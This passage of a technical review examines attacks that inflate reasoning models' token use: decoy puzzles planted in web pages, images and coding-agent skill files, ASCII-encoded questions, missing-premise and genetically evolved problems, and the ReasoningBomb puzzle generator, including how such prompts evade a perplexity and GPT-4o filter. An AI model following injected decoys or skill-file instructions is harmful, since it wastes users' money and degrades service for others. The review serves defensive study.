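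Every decoy lengthened reasoning on every model. Decoys tuned on o1 even did slightly better on DeepSeek-R1 than those tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself, though with five questions that gap could easily be luck. The worst substitute for the target model was o1-mini, a small, cheap model and so the obvious choice for an attacker on a budget. A decoy tuned on it multiplied the length of o1's reasoning by only 2.9, while the hand-written generic decoy had managed 9.7 without any search. Tuning on the wrong substitute can apparently make a decoy worse.

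The attack also worked at all three of o1's effort settings.

| Effort | Without decoy | With decoy | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 14.3× |
| Medium | 751 | 7,313 | 9.7× |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 12.6× |

Low effort has the highest ratio only because its baseline is so small. The attack added about half as many tokens at low effort as at high, and so cost about half as much. But o1 at low effort with the decoy still used six times as many tokens as o1 at high effort without it, so lowering the setting reduces the damage but falls far short of preventing it.

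### Images

Kumar and colleagues also put decoys into pictures. They made 30 images of everyday things such as cars, fruit and animals. Half were plain, and the other half contained extra material for the model to work through. One picture of a cat included questions about Suprematist art and cat facts in Swahili. The user's question was always simple, such as what to know about a cat.

Altered pictures increased reasoning by between 1.5 and 2.7 times. In single examples with GPT-5, an altered picture of an apple raised reasoning from 576 tokens to 1,664, and one of a cat raised it from 704 to 1,408. These increases are about a thousand tokens or less, while the text decoy typically added several thousand.

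Some of the altered pictures may also not count as decoys. They were posters full of facts about the subject, and GPT-5 used those facts in its replies, mentioning for example that a cat has about 230 bones. The replies to the cat question changed noticeably, from advice on care to general facts. A user who asks about cats and supplies a poster about them presumably wants the model to read it, so part of the extra reasoning was ordinary work on a busier picture.

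### Coding agents

Coding agents read many files that their users did not write, so an attacker can plant a decoy in several places. Kumar and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They built 90 small software projects with a decoy and 90 without. Thirty of the decoys were in the README, the file that introduces a project; 30 were in the code; and 30 were in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The agents had to write Python applications, such as a blackjack game, and the decoy was usually a Markov decision process.

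The largest increase in token use in the results table is 12.7×, from a poisoned skill file. The abstract gives 17×, which the table does not support. The effect varied widely between agents, and in Codex a poisoned skill file raised token use only about fourfold. It makes sense that skill files produced the strongest result, because an agent loads them to follow their instructions but reads a README mostly for information.

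All the finished programs passed their unit tests, which are automatic checks that code does what it should. This is better evidence that the attack preserved the answers than a language model's assessment of a reply, but it shows only that the programs work. The agents sometimes wrote an extra script to solve the decoy instead of working it out in their reasoning. If such a script stayed in the project, a programmer reviewing the changes would find a file unrelated to the blackjack task.

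A script may also reduce the number of tokens an agent uses on the decoy. Estimating state values by hand takes thousands of reasoning tokens, while a short program does it at once, and a chatbot without tools cannot run one. The published figures cannot show how many tokens agents saved this way, because they are totals for whole runs and do not isolate the step at which an agent met the decoy.

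Other researchers have seen agents react in similarly varied ways. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, gave agents built on the OpenClaw platform a malicious skill that demanded a long verification procedure over many tool calls. Token use rose by a factor of 2 to 16 across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' reactions included simply complying, writing scripts unprompted, and going through long stretches of trial and error.

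A skill file can also make an agent waste tokens without containing a puzzle. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SkillBloat*, had a language model rewrite 50 real skills to call for extra checks, reports and retries that looked like part of the job. For each skill, they tried 15 kinds of extra work, chose the one that used the most tokens, and refined it over five more rounds. They tested Codex with two OpenAI models and Claude Code with two models from the open GLM family. Average increases in token use ranged from 5.4× to 10.1×, and the largest for a single task was 75.9×. The cost of one very simple task on GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, according to a language model that judged the results.

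These numbers are not directly comparable with OverThink's. Zheng and Chen counted all tokens, including the input that an agent rereads at every step, and they reported the best of about 20 attempts per task, which inflates the average because runs are noisy. For one model, five more rewrites drawn without feedback from earlier runs raised the average from 7.5× to 9.0×, and feedback raised it only slightly further, to 9.3×. But the medians, between 4× and 6.1×, show that ordinary-looking instructions can multiply an agent's token use without a sink task that a defender could search for.

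### Whether newer models are more vulnerable

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are more vulnerable to OverThink, because they cost more per token and use more tokens under attack. With the decoy present, Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Claude Fable 5 used 3,900, 2.3 times as many. The count rose from 2,180 for o3-mini to about 3,600 for GPT-5. In the text, the researchers call this a 1.3-fold rise, but the counts give nearly 1.7.

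These are the figures that matter to whoever pays the bill, because more tokens at a higher price make each poisoned page more expensive. They do not show that newer models are easier to distract, since a model that reasons longer about everything will also reason longer under attack. Claude 3.7 normally used 340 tokens on these questions, so the decoy multiplied its reasoning by five. If Fable 5 normally used 780, its inflation factor would also be five.

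The two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-5, have baselines to compare. On FreshQA, both started at about 560 reasoning tokens (another passage gives 640 for GPT-5), and the decoy multiplied that by about four for o3-mini and six for GPT-5, so the newer model looks more susceptible there. On SQuAD, their baselines were also almost equal, but o3-mini used more tokens under attack, at 4,900 compared with 2,940 for GPT-5. The trend also depends on which older model is used for comparison. The older o1 used 7,150 tokens on FreshQA under attack, about twice as many as GPT-5, so a comparison that started from o1 would have shown newer models improving.

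Zheng and Chen's results also do not fit a simple trend. Relative to each model's own baseline, their attack inflated the more advanced model in each pair less: GPT-5.5 by 6.0× compared with 10.1× for GPT-5.4 Mini, and GLM-5 by 5.4× compared with 9.3× for GLM-4.7-Flash. Both pairs compare a full-sized model with a small, fast one, so size could explain the difference as well as age. Their attack also did not use a planted puzzle. The OverThink experiments show only that the decoy still works on recent models and that each success can cost more than it used to.

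## Attacks that alter the question: encoded characters and contradictory premises

A decoy is a separate piece of text, so anyone who finds it can delete it without changing the user's question. Two other attacks create extra work by altering the question itself. One replaces parts of the question with a numerical code that the model has to decode. The other removes or mixes up facts the question depends on, so the model looks for an answer that may not exist.

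### Writing letters as numbers in changing bases

ASCII is a standard that computers use to store characters as numbers. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the characters in a question with their ASCII numbers and writes each number in a different base. In base 7, for example, the digits count ones, sevens and forty-nines, instead of the ones, tens and hundreds of ordinary base 10.

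Take the word "cat". Its letters have the ASCII numbers 99, 97 and 116. Suppose the attacker's program picks base 7 for the first letter, base 5 for the second and base 12 for the third. It then writes 201, 342 and 98. To recover the word, the model has to work out

- 2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 1 = 99, which is "c"
- 3 × 25 + 4 × 5 + 2 = 97, which is "a"
- 9 × 12 + 8 = 116, which is "t".

The program picks a new base between 2 and 36 for each character, so the model cannot repeat the same calculation throughout. It never picks base 10, which would show the ASCII number directly. The attacker also sets ρ, the share of encodable characters to encode. For a question with n encodable characters, the program encodes ρn of them, rounded up, so 200 such characters and ρ = 0.5 give the model 100 conversions. The program then adds a note that explains how to read the code. Like the best decoys, the decoding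 task is a long series of small steps that the model can check.

Zhu and colleagues designed the attack because they consider fixed decoys unreliable. In their view, a strong model recognises a decoy as irrelevant and ignores it, while a weaker one is so distracted that it fails the user's task.

### Longer responses, mostly correct answers

They compared the two attacks on OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini and on the open models QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. Two of the four benchmarks test programming. HumanEval has 164 short problems, and they drew 150 from the harder BigCodeBench-Complete. The table gives the average response length in tokens, including the visible answer, with accuracy in brackets.

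| Benchmark and model | Unaltered question | With decoy | With encoded characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, o3 | 769 (97.6%) | 951 (97.0%) | 2,153 (97.6%) |
| HumanEval, o3-mini | 839 (97.0%) | 9,200 (95.7%) | 2,999 (96.3%) |
| HumanEval, QwQ-32B | 2,823 (97.0%) | 8,988 (73.8%) | 5,266 (97.0%) |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-32B | 3,413 (97.6%) | 7,540 (65.9%) | 5,535 (97.6%) |
| BigCodeBench, o3 | 1,590 (62.7%) | 1,971 (62.7%) | 3,355 (66.0%) |
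| BigCodeBench, o3-mini | 1,496 (71.3%) | 9,467 (59.3%) | 4,138 (69.3%) |
| BigCodeBench, QwQ-32B | 4,535 (63.3%) | 12,818 (15.3%) | 8,891 (64.0%) |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3-32B | 5,290 (64.7%) | 10,338 (22.0%) | 7,739 (63.3%) |

The headline result is for o3 on HumanEval, where responses became 2.8 times as long ("over 2.7 times" in the abstract) and took 36 seconds instead of 17. In the first version of the paper, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that responses grew from 757 to 1,928 tokens, a factor of about 2.5.

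The other two benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Encoded questions made responses to these exams only 1.1 to 1.6 times as long, largely because the normal responses were already long. o3 still added more tokens per response on AIME (over 3,200) than on HumanEval (about 1,400).

Encoding did not change accuracy on the programming problems on average. On AIME, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points in seven of the eight comparisons. The individual figures are noisy because each year's AIME set has only 30 problems. For example, o3's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 90.0% to 83.3% in the first version of the study but rose from 83.3% to 87.5% in the later one. Still, a small loss on hard mathematics seems likely.

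The criticism of decoys is only partly right. The decoy barely affected o3, and it ruined the open models' answers on BigCodeBench. But on HumanEval it made o3-mini use three times as many tokens as the encoded characters did, while lowering its accuracy by 1.3 points. In every programming comparison that did not involve o3, the decoy produced longer responses than the encoded characters. It also worked on GPT-5, a newer model than o3, when Kumar and colleagues planted it in Wikipedia articles. The setting probably explains much of the difference. In the example that Zhu and colleagues print, the decoy appears as "retrieved context" for a programming task that needs no outside material, so the model can reasonably ignore it.

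### The note does most of the work

A test by Zhu and colleagues suggests that a model doesn't have to decode the characters to understand the question, contrary to their own argument. When they removed the explanatory note and reran the attack on BigCodeBench, QwQ-32B's responses shrank from 8,891 tokens to 5,122, and Qwen3-32B's from 7,739 to 5,347. Without any attack, the two models used 4,535 and 5,290 tokens. The note therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the increase in QwQ-32B and almost all of it in Qwen3-32B.

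Without the note, the models apparently guessed the words from context, as a person can fill the gap in "p_ndas" in a line of Python code without doing arithmetic. Guessing took little reasoning, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by nearly five points, so either some guesses were wrong or the clutter interfered. Most of the extra reasoning came from an explicit instruction to decode, much as a decoy depends on an instruction to solve it.

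Encoding more characters lengthened responses until ρ reached about 0.5, after which length levelled off, perhaps because the models could no longer decode the question properly. Accuracy tended to fall as ρ rose. Zhu and colleagues recommend a ρ between 0.4 and 0.6. They expect stronger models to tolerate more encoding and eventually to work out the code without a note, but they have not shown this.

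### How visible the altered text is

Zhu and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the answer stays correct, but the altered question is easy to spot. At the recommended settings, about half the letters turn into digits and brackets, and the note explains the code in plain English. A simple pattern search would find the format they tested, although an attacker could change the brackets.

How much this matters depends on who sends the question. An attacker may type it into a free service, such as Zhu and colleagues' example of Google AI Studio. Nobody else then reads the question or the answer, so a correct answer helps the attacker only by making the traffic look ordinary.

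Zhu and colleagues propose an indirect injection, in which the attacker encodes part of a page that an application will read. Their experiments encode the question itself, so the results do not show how well the injection would work. In an injection, the user's question would arrive in plain text, and the model would decode the page only if the answer depended on the encoded part or if it followed the note anyway. Visitors to the page would also see broken words.

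### Why models circle when a premise is missing

The second attack grew out of research on unanswerable questions. For example, if James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. If a question asks for his weekly total but leaves out the length of each sprint, the right response is to say that the length is missing.

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define such questions precisely. Let P be the given facts, or premises, let Q be the question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from P. Removing a premise p creates a missing-premise problem if

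|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without p, Q)| ≠ 1.

With all the facts, exactly one answer follows. Without p, there are either several possible answers or none.

Fan and colleagues built 990 problems of this kind. Some were formulas with undefined variables, and some paired the facts of one school problem with the question from another. Most were ordinary word problems with one necessary number removed. The table shows average response lengths in tokens for this last kind, made from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

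| Model | Complete problem | Premise missing | Abstained when premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (not a reasoning model) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, while the conventional models wrote slightly less. Longer reasoning did not generally help models detect the missing premise, although o1 abstained more often than either conventional model in the table. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked only "What is the value of a?" and used thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

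The models usually detected the gap early. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its GSM8K responses, on average by about the second step. Its responses still averaged 54 steps. In the reasoning that Fan and colleagues examined, the model reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant, questioned the guess and started again. The words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about 45 times per response, against about four times for complete problems.

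Fan and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers typically reward reasoning models for correct answers and do little to limit length. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) adds that this training often assumes a valid solution exists, so models get little practice at stopping when there isn't one. Fan and colleagues also passed the habit to a small conventional model by training it on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. The model then wrote longer responses to all kinds of problems and abstained less often.

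A bad first guess may also cause overthinking. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models form a preliminary answer as soon as they read a question, and reflect excessively when their later reasoning contradicts it. If the question leaves out a necessary fact, the model cannot resolve that contradiction from the question alone.

More recent work confirms that models notice when information is missing, but suggests that the extra length of their reasoning depends on the prompt. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models from six families. They told the models that information might be missing and that, if so, they should abstain and stop as soon as possible. The models typically noticed the missing information within the first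 quarter of their reasoning and then kept going. But they reasoned only somewhat longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the researchers put the probability of any real difference at 85%. In the same study, 83 people took about equally long on both kinds of question. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) likewise reports that a two-sentence instruction permitting abstention markedly changed how often a model abstained. Comparison with Fan and colleagues' results is rough because the models and questions differ, but an operator can probably reduce the problem by telling the model that it may decline to answer.

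### Breeding broken problems

Fan and colleagues studied a flaw in reasoning models and built their problems with a good deal of manual work. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned the flaw into an automated black-box attack using a genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of candidates, then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next generation.

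A language model splits each of ten ordinary mathematics problems into a list of premises and a final question. The algorithm can then swap the final questions of two problems, swap one premise between them, delete a premise, or add a premise from another problem. Wang and colleagues call it hierarchical because it changes both whole questions and single premises. The highest-scoring problems pass into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm draws the other parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. A full search takes five generations and about 60 queries to the target model.

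In one example's original problem, a woman throws some roses out of a vase, adds new ones and ends up with 23. The question was how many she had cut. After four generations, the problem also included a man who had sold 90 pastries, and the question had become how many pencils and crayons the woman had. Wang and colleagues describe the original as coherent, but in it the woman throws four roses out of a vase that holds two.

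The score, or fitness, of a problem x is

f(x) = α · L(x) + (1 − α) · M(x).

L is based on the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. M is based on how often the reasoning contains words that suggest hesitation, such as "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The program expresses both as standard deviations above or below the average for that generation, which puts a count of thousands of tokens and a count of a few dozen words on the same scale. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.7, a problem that is two standard deviations above average in length and one above in hesitation scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

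Although the goal is length, Wang and colleagues also reward hesitation. They argue that a search for length alone gets stuck on problems that merely produce wordy responses, while hesitation identifies problems that make a model reason in circles. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the final generation averaged 18,315 tokens with the mixed score (α = 0.7) and 6,258 with length alone. The mixed score also did better on two easier datasets. The size of the benefit is uncertain because these searches are small and erratic. In a separate test, the length-only search on MATH averaged 15,611 tokens, though the settings may have differed.

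With o3, whose raw reasoning is hidden, an attacker can only look for hesitation in the summary or the reply.

### How much longer the responses became

The main experiment used MATH, GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of elementary-school word problems. The table gives average response lengths for the original problems, the missing-premise problems that Fan and colleagues made, and the problems in the last generation of the search.

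| Dataset and model | Original | Missing premise | Genetic search | Search ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, DeepSeek-R1 | 202 | 2,319 | 3,589 | 17.8× |
| SVAMP, Qwen3-Thinking | 634 | 2,231 | 5,447 | 8.6× |
| SVAMP, o3 | 239 | 620 | 3,346 | 14.0× |
| SVAMP, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 455 | 380 | 594 | 1.3× |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 | 343 | 3,093 | 4,121 | 12.0× |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-Thinking | 765 | 1,521 | 4,082 | 5.3× |
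| GSM8K, o3 | 367 | 1,038 | 1,405 | 3.8× |
| GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 530 | 409 | 987 | 1.9× |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 | 24.8× |
| MATH, Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 | 3.6× |
| MATH, o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 | 4.2× |

The search produced longer responses than the missing-premise problems in all 12 comparisons. They were usually 1.3 to 2.7 times as long, and 5.4 times as long for o3 on SVAMP. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted both attacks on the two easier datasets, where it wrote slightly less than usual when a premise was missing.

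The abstract's figure of 26.1× compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response on MATH before the attack, 467 tokens, with its longest after it, 12,206. The table's 24.8× compares the averages, 355 and 8,817. Both starting points are suspiciously low for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. In another experiment in the same paper, the model averaged 1,259 tokens on unaltered MATH problems, and Fan and colleagues measured 3,200 on the ones they used. With a starting point of 1,259, the increase in the average would be sevenfold.

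The table reports one run from ten randomly chosen problems, so a few easy ones could have lowered the average. Wang and colleagues later repeated the search ten times on each dataset with new starting problems. The average response grew about 11-fold on SVAMP and GSM8K and eightfold on MATH, and in every run the search produced problems that drew longer responses than both the original and the missing-premise problems. These are better estimates of the attack's strength than 26.1×, but they still compare problems selected for long responses with unselected problems.

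An attacker can also run the search on a cheaper model. Wang and colleagues evolved problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and gave them to the four targets unchanged. On SVAMP, o3's average rose from 117 tokens to 825. Across all targets and datasets, token counts increased by between 1.7 and 9.3 times. In five of the 12 cases, the problems evolved on Qwen3-14B produced longer responses than those evolved on the target itself, which suggests that searching on the target adds less than the main table implies.

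The altered problems are short, so a limit on input length would not stop the attack. On MATH, the search needed 99 input tokens to produce a response of 32,768 tokens, while an earlier attack relies on prompts of about 2,500 tokens. Average response length also grew outside mathematics, roughly sixfold on HumanEval, fourfold on a set of scientific reasoning problems and threefold on open-ended conversation.

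### Whether there is an answer to preserve

An encoded question has the same answer as the original, so researchers can check whether the attack preserved the answer. In the programming tests, it nearly always did.

Wang and colleagues measured only length. Accuracy would mean little for many of their problems because they have no correct answer, as when a problem gives facts about roses and asks for a number of pencils. The best response is a short statement that the question cannot be answered, which also defeats the attack. If the model instead reasons for 10,000 tokens and then invents a number, the user gets a false answer as well as a delay.

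Some changes leave the answer intact. A model can ignore an extra premise about pastries in a question about roses and still answer correctly. One of the sample problems that Wang and colleagues print from the search appears to be complete. It asks for the total number of candles and torches in a house, supplies every number needed, and has the answer 56. The search rewards long reasoning whatever the cause, so it can keep a sound problem that produces a long response. An attacker who wanted correct answers could restrict the search to such cases, but the reasoning would probably be shorter.

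The experiments also assume that the attacker writes the whole question. An indirect attack might instead delete a fact from a page that users ask about. Unlike encoded characters or a decoy, this would leave nothing strange on the page. But the model may report that the fact isn't there, or search for it elsewhere. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this.

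## Attacks that search for long reasoning directly: ReasoningBomb, suffixes and backdoors

Wang and colleagues' genetic search tests each candidate question by letting the target model finish reasoning. As the search finds questions that cause longer reasoning, each test takes longer and costs more if the attacker pays by the token. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a language model to write puzzles and scoring each puzzle with a quick estimate of how much reasoning it will cause.

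The assumed attacker is a subscriber who types the puzzles in directly, perhaps from several accounts. The subscriber pays a flat fee for a limited number of messages, so the provider absorbs the cost of the extra reasoning. Decoys usually fail because the model skips them as irrelevant, but it cannot skip a puzzle that is the whole question.

### What a practical attack needs

Liu and colleagues argue that an attack of this kind needs amplification, stealth and what they call optimisability.

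Amplification means that a short prompt causes a long response. They measure it as

A = (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / input tokens.

Amplification, the number of tokens a model writes for each token it reads, is different from the inflation factor, which compares reasoning with and without an attack. Even a harmless question can have high amplification. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the tested models wrote 36 tokens for every token they read.

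The paper offers a proof that, among prompts that push a model to its output limit, the shortest ones cost the provider most. This holds if the model may fill whatever remains of its context window (the most text it can handle at once), because a shorter prompt leaves more room for output. Under a fixed output cap the claim is false, because the output has the same length either way and a longer prompt raises the total in the paper's own cost formula. Short prompts still have other advantages, such as fitting within limits on input length.

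Stealth means that the prompts and responses look like ordinary use. Some earlier attacks used gibberish, which is easy to catch with a perplexity filter because the filter measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The formal argument for stealth is also too strong. It assumes that a detector will catch nearly all attack traffic if it differs enough from ordinary traffic, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But if 1% of attack prompts contained a symbol that ordinary users never type, the divergence would be infinite, yet a detector looking for the symbol would catch only that 1%. The practical advice to avoid gibberish is still sound.

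Optimisability means that the attacker can keep improving the prompts without the search grinding to a halt. If the attacker measures success by running the target model, the number of tests N that fit into a time T is at most

N = T / (c + κ · L · (1 + r)),

where c is a fixed overhead per test, κ the time per token, L the length of the prompt and r the average amplification so far. As r rises, N falls. Liu and colleagues timed seven puzzles of increasing strength on an open 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The weakest took 23 seconds and the strongest 191. At those speeds, ten hours would allow about 1,500 tests of puzzles like the weakest but fewer than 190 of puzzles like the strongest. An attacker can soften the problem by running tests in parallel or cutting responses off early, so it makes a search expensive without ruling it out.

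### Training a model to write the puzzles

After a language model reads a prompt, its internal state already contains some information about how long it will reason. Liu and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, write about 1,000 puzzles. For each puzzle, they recorded the 32-billion-parameter model's internal state after it had read the puzzle and the number of reasoning tokens it then wrote, up to a limit of 16,384. They trained a small neural network to predict the token count from the internal state. The network can score a new puzzle once the large model has read it, without waiting for an answer, so a puzzle that would cause ten minutes of reasoning takes no longer to score than an easy one.

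The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the true lengths on the puzzles used to train the predictor. The correlation was 0.56 on puzzles held back from training, and also 0.56 on a different model, Qwen3-32B. The lower figures are the fair measure of the predictor's accuracy. All three correlations exclude puzzles that hit the token limit, which are the ones an attacker would most like to identify. Given two held-back puzzles, the predictor picked the one with the longer reasoning 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

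According to the paper, each prediction takes about 0.2 milliseconds. A model of this size can't read a prompt that quickly, even on the paper's eight-GPU server, so the figure probably covers only the small network. With the time to read the prompt included, a prediction would still be far quicker than a 23-second test.

The attacker model is another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained in two stages. First it learns from 100 sample puzzles to stay within a length limit. Liu and colleagues trained three versions, with limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The second stage is 150 rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes eight puzzles, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write puzzles like the better-scoring ones. A puzzle over the length limit scores zero, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the text natural.

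The score has two parts. The first depends on the predicted number of reasoning tokens, P:

length score = (ln(1 + P) − 6) / 2.

A puzzle with a predicted length of 1,000 tokens scores about 0.45, and one with 20,000 scores about 1.95. The second part rewards puzzles that differ from the other seven in the group. Without it, the attacker model ended up writing almost the same puzzle every time, which would let a provider recognise repeats.

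The training also seems to have exploited the predictor's errors. By the end, the 512-token version had an average length score of about 3.46, which corresponds to a predicted 400,000 reasoning tokens, although the predictor's training examples were no longer than 16,384. This version had the highest score of the three, but its puzzles caused less reasoning than the 256-token version's. Many puzzles evidently did cause long reasoning, but the score no longer reliably indicated which caused the most.

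### How long the models reasoned

Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on ten models, eight of them reasoning models. The table gives the average length of the whole response in tokens. Qwen3-8B wrote the "untrained puzzles" on request, in non-reasoning mode and without attack training. The last column is for the 256-token version of ReasoningBomb.

| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | OverThink decoy | Untrained puzzles | ReasoningBomb |
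|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 1,067 | 15,721 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 31,498 | 21,133 | 30,924 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 4,464 | 23,191 | 6,947 | 23,692 | 28,537 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 9,586 | 15,952 | 22,597 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 2,555 | 14,469 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 10,754 | 20,465 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 11,301 | 6,400 | 6,783 |
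| Gemini 3 Pro | 781 | 11,534 | 5,415 | 15,949 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 195 | 3,738 | 100 | 2,958 | 4,148 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 48 | 3,325 | 58 | 2,303 | 2,688 |
| Average | 1,158 | 11,926 | 7,928 | 13,904 | 18,759 |

The eight reasoning models used 19,263 reasoning tokens on average. The headline figure of six to seven times as many tokens as for benign queries is based on the average of two sets of ordinary questions. The responses were 16 times as long as those to SimpleQA and 4.4 times as long as those to SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that Kumar and colleagues also tried as decoys.

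The closest competitor to ReasoningBomb was Qwen3-8B without any attack training. Its puzzles drew responses about three quarters as long as ReasoningBomb's did, so the predictor and the reinforcement learning made responses 35% longer. An attacker who can't train a model would lose relatively little by just asking an existing model for hard puzzles.

The figures for the three commercial models are rough because the researchers used only a tenth of each set of prompts, to limit the burden on those services. They ran 15 ReasoningBomb puzzles and three AIME problems, three times each. On GPT-5, OverThink's decoy did better than the puzzles. The reasoning count for Claude looks too low. It covers only 6,933 of the 24,701 tokens, which would mean that Claude wrote visible answers of nearly 18,000 tokens to short puzzles. The count may include only the summary of Claude's reasoning that Anthropic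 returns.

The shortest puzzles, which had a 128-token limit, had the highest amplification. They averaged about 60 tokens and drew responses 287 times as long. Puzzles with a 256-token limit had an amplification of 104 but drew longer responses, which cost the provider more.

The attacker model's instructions allowed unsolvable puzzles, and nobody checked the answers. In one demonstration, DeepSeek's web chat spent 654 seconds on a word puzzle that no English word satisfies, then answered with an invented word. In another, it took more than 13 minutes to conclude that, strictly speaking, there was no solution. So some of the long reasoning probably has the same cause as in the missing-premise problems, where the model keeps looking for an answer that doesn't exist.

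To test stealth, Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with GPT-4o, which judged each prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of each response. The combination caught 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb attacks on Qwen3-32B, 10% of the OverThink decoys, and every prompt from two older attacks, Engorgio and AutoDoS. But the instructions to GPT-4o listed puzzles and complex reasoning as normal requests. GPT-4o was supposed to flag hidden impossible requirements, which it could often have found only by working through the puzzle. The result shows that the attacks pass as ordinary puzzles. A provider willing to restrict all puzzles could catch many more attacks, but would also restrict users who like puzzles.

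### What one request in ten could do to a server

Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on other users. They modelled one copy of a language model on a server with eight GPUs, which handled requests one at a time in order of arrival. Up to 10% of the requests were ReasoningBomb puzzles from attackers, and the rest were SimpleQA questions from ordinary users. The table shows the results at 10%.

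| Cap on response length (tokens) | Attackers' share of compute time | Ordinary requests served per minute, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 27.4% | 9.65 → 6.90 |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 8.69 → 5.73 |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 7.89 → 4.36 |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 8.52 → 4.28 |

With the highest cap, attackers took 20.7% of compute time even when they sent only 1% of the requests.

These shares depend heavily on what ordinary users ask. If one request in ten is malicious and takes k times as long as an ordinary one, the attackers' share of the time is 0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9). With k = 16, the ratio between ReasoningBomb and SimpleQA responses in the main experiment, this gives 64%, which matches the simulation. If ordinary users asked questions like those in SimpleBench, k would be about 4.4 and the share about 33%. A service whose customers mostly write code or solve hard problems would lose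 a smaller share of its time to attackers, although its ordinary load would already be higher.

Two more assumptions make the simulation less applicable to a large provider. Commercial servers usually process many requests at once, so one long response does not block everyone else. Generating 10% of the traffic at a service with hundreds of millions of users would also take an enormous number of accounts. A company that runs one model on its own server is much closer to the simulated case.

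The two columns of results are also slightly inconsistent. If attackers took 64.3% of the time on a server that handles one request at a time, ordinary users should have got about 36% of their normal service, but they got 50%, so the figures are best read as rough estimates.

### Searching with queries: POT and ThinkTrap

Other attackers run a model for every test. *POT* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a short phrase that an attacker could add to somebody else's question through a malicious browser extension or a website that suggests prompts. The phrase asks the model to examine the question more thoroughly, for example by considering other interpretations. It contains no puzzle, so it resembles something a careful user might write.

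GPT-4o proposes up to 30 phrases per round for 50 rounds, with the best earlier phrases and their scores in its prompt. Another model inserts each phrase into a question, and DeepSeek-R1 answers the result. The score is

S = α × inflation factor + β × (1 if the answer stays the same, otherwise 0).

The weights α and β determine how heavily a changed answer is penalized relative to the gain from longer reasoning. Suppose one phrase multiplies reasoning by eight but changes the answer, while another multiplies it by six without changing the answer. The second phrase scores higher if β is more than twice α. After each round, the program keeps the 40 best phrases and picks the 30 of them that differ most in meaning, so that the search does not settle on a single wording.

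The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens on three sets of mathematics problems, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | MathQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 712 → 5,978 (95% → 90%) | 1,723 → 11,209 (98% → 94%) | 6,272 → 19,306 (96% → 93%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 877 → 6,878 (97% → 93%) | 1,903 → 13,611 (96% → 93%) | 5,766 → 15,634 (94% → 92%) |
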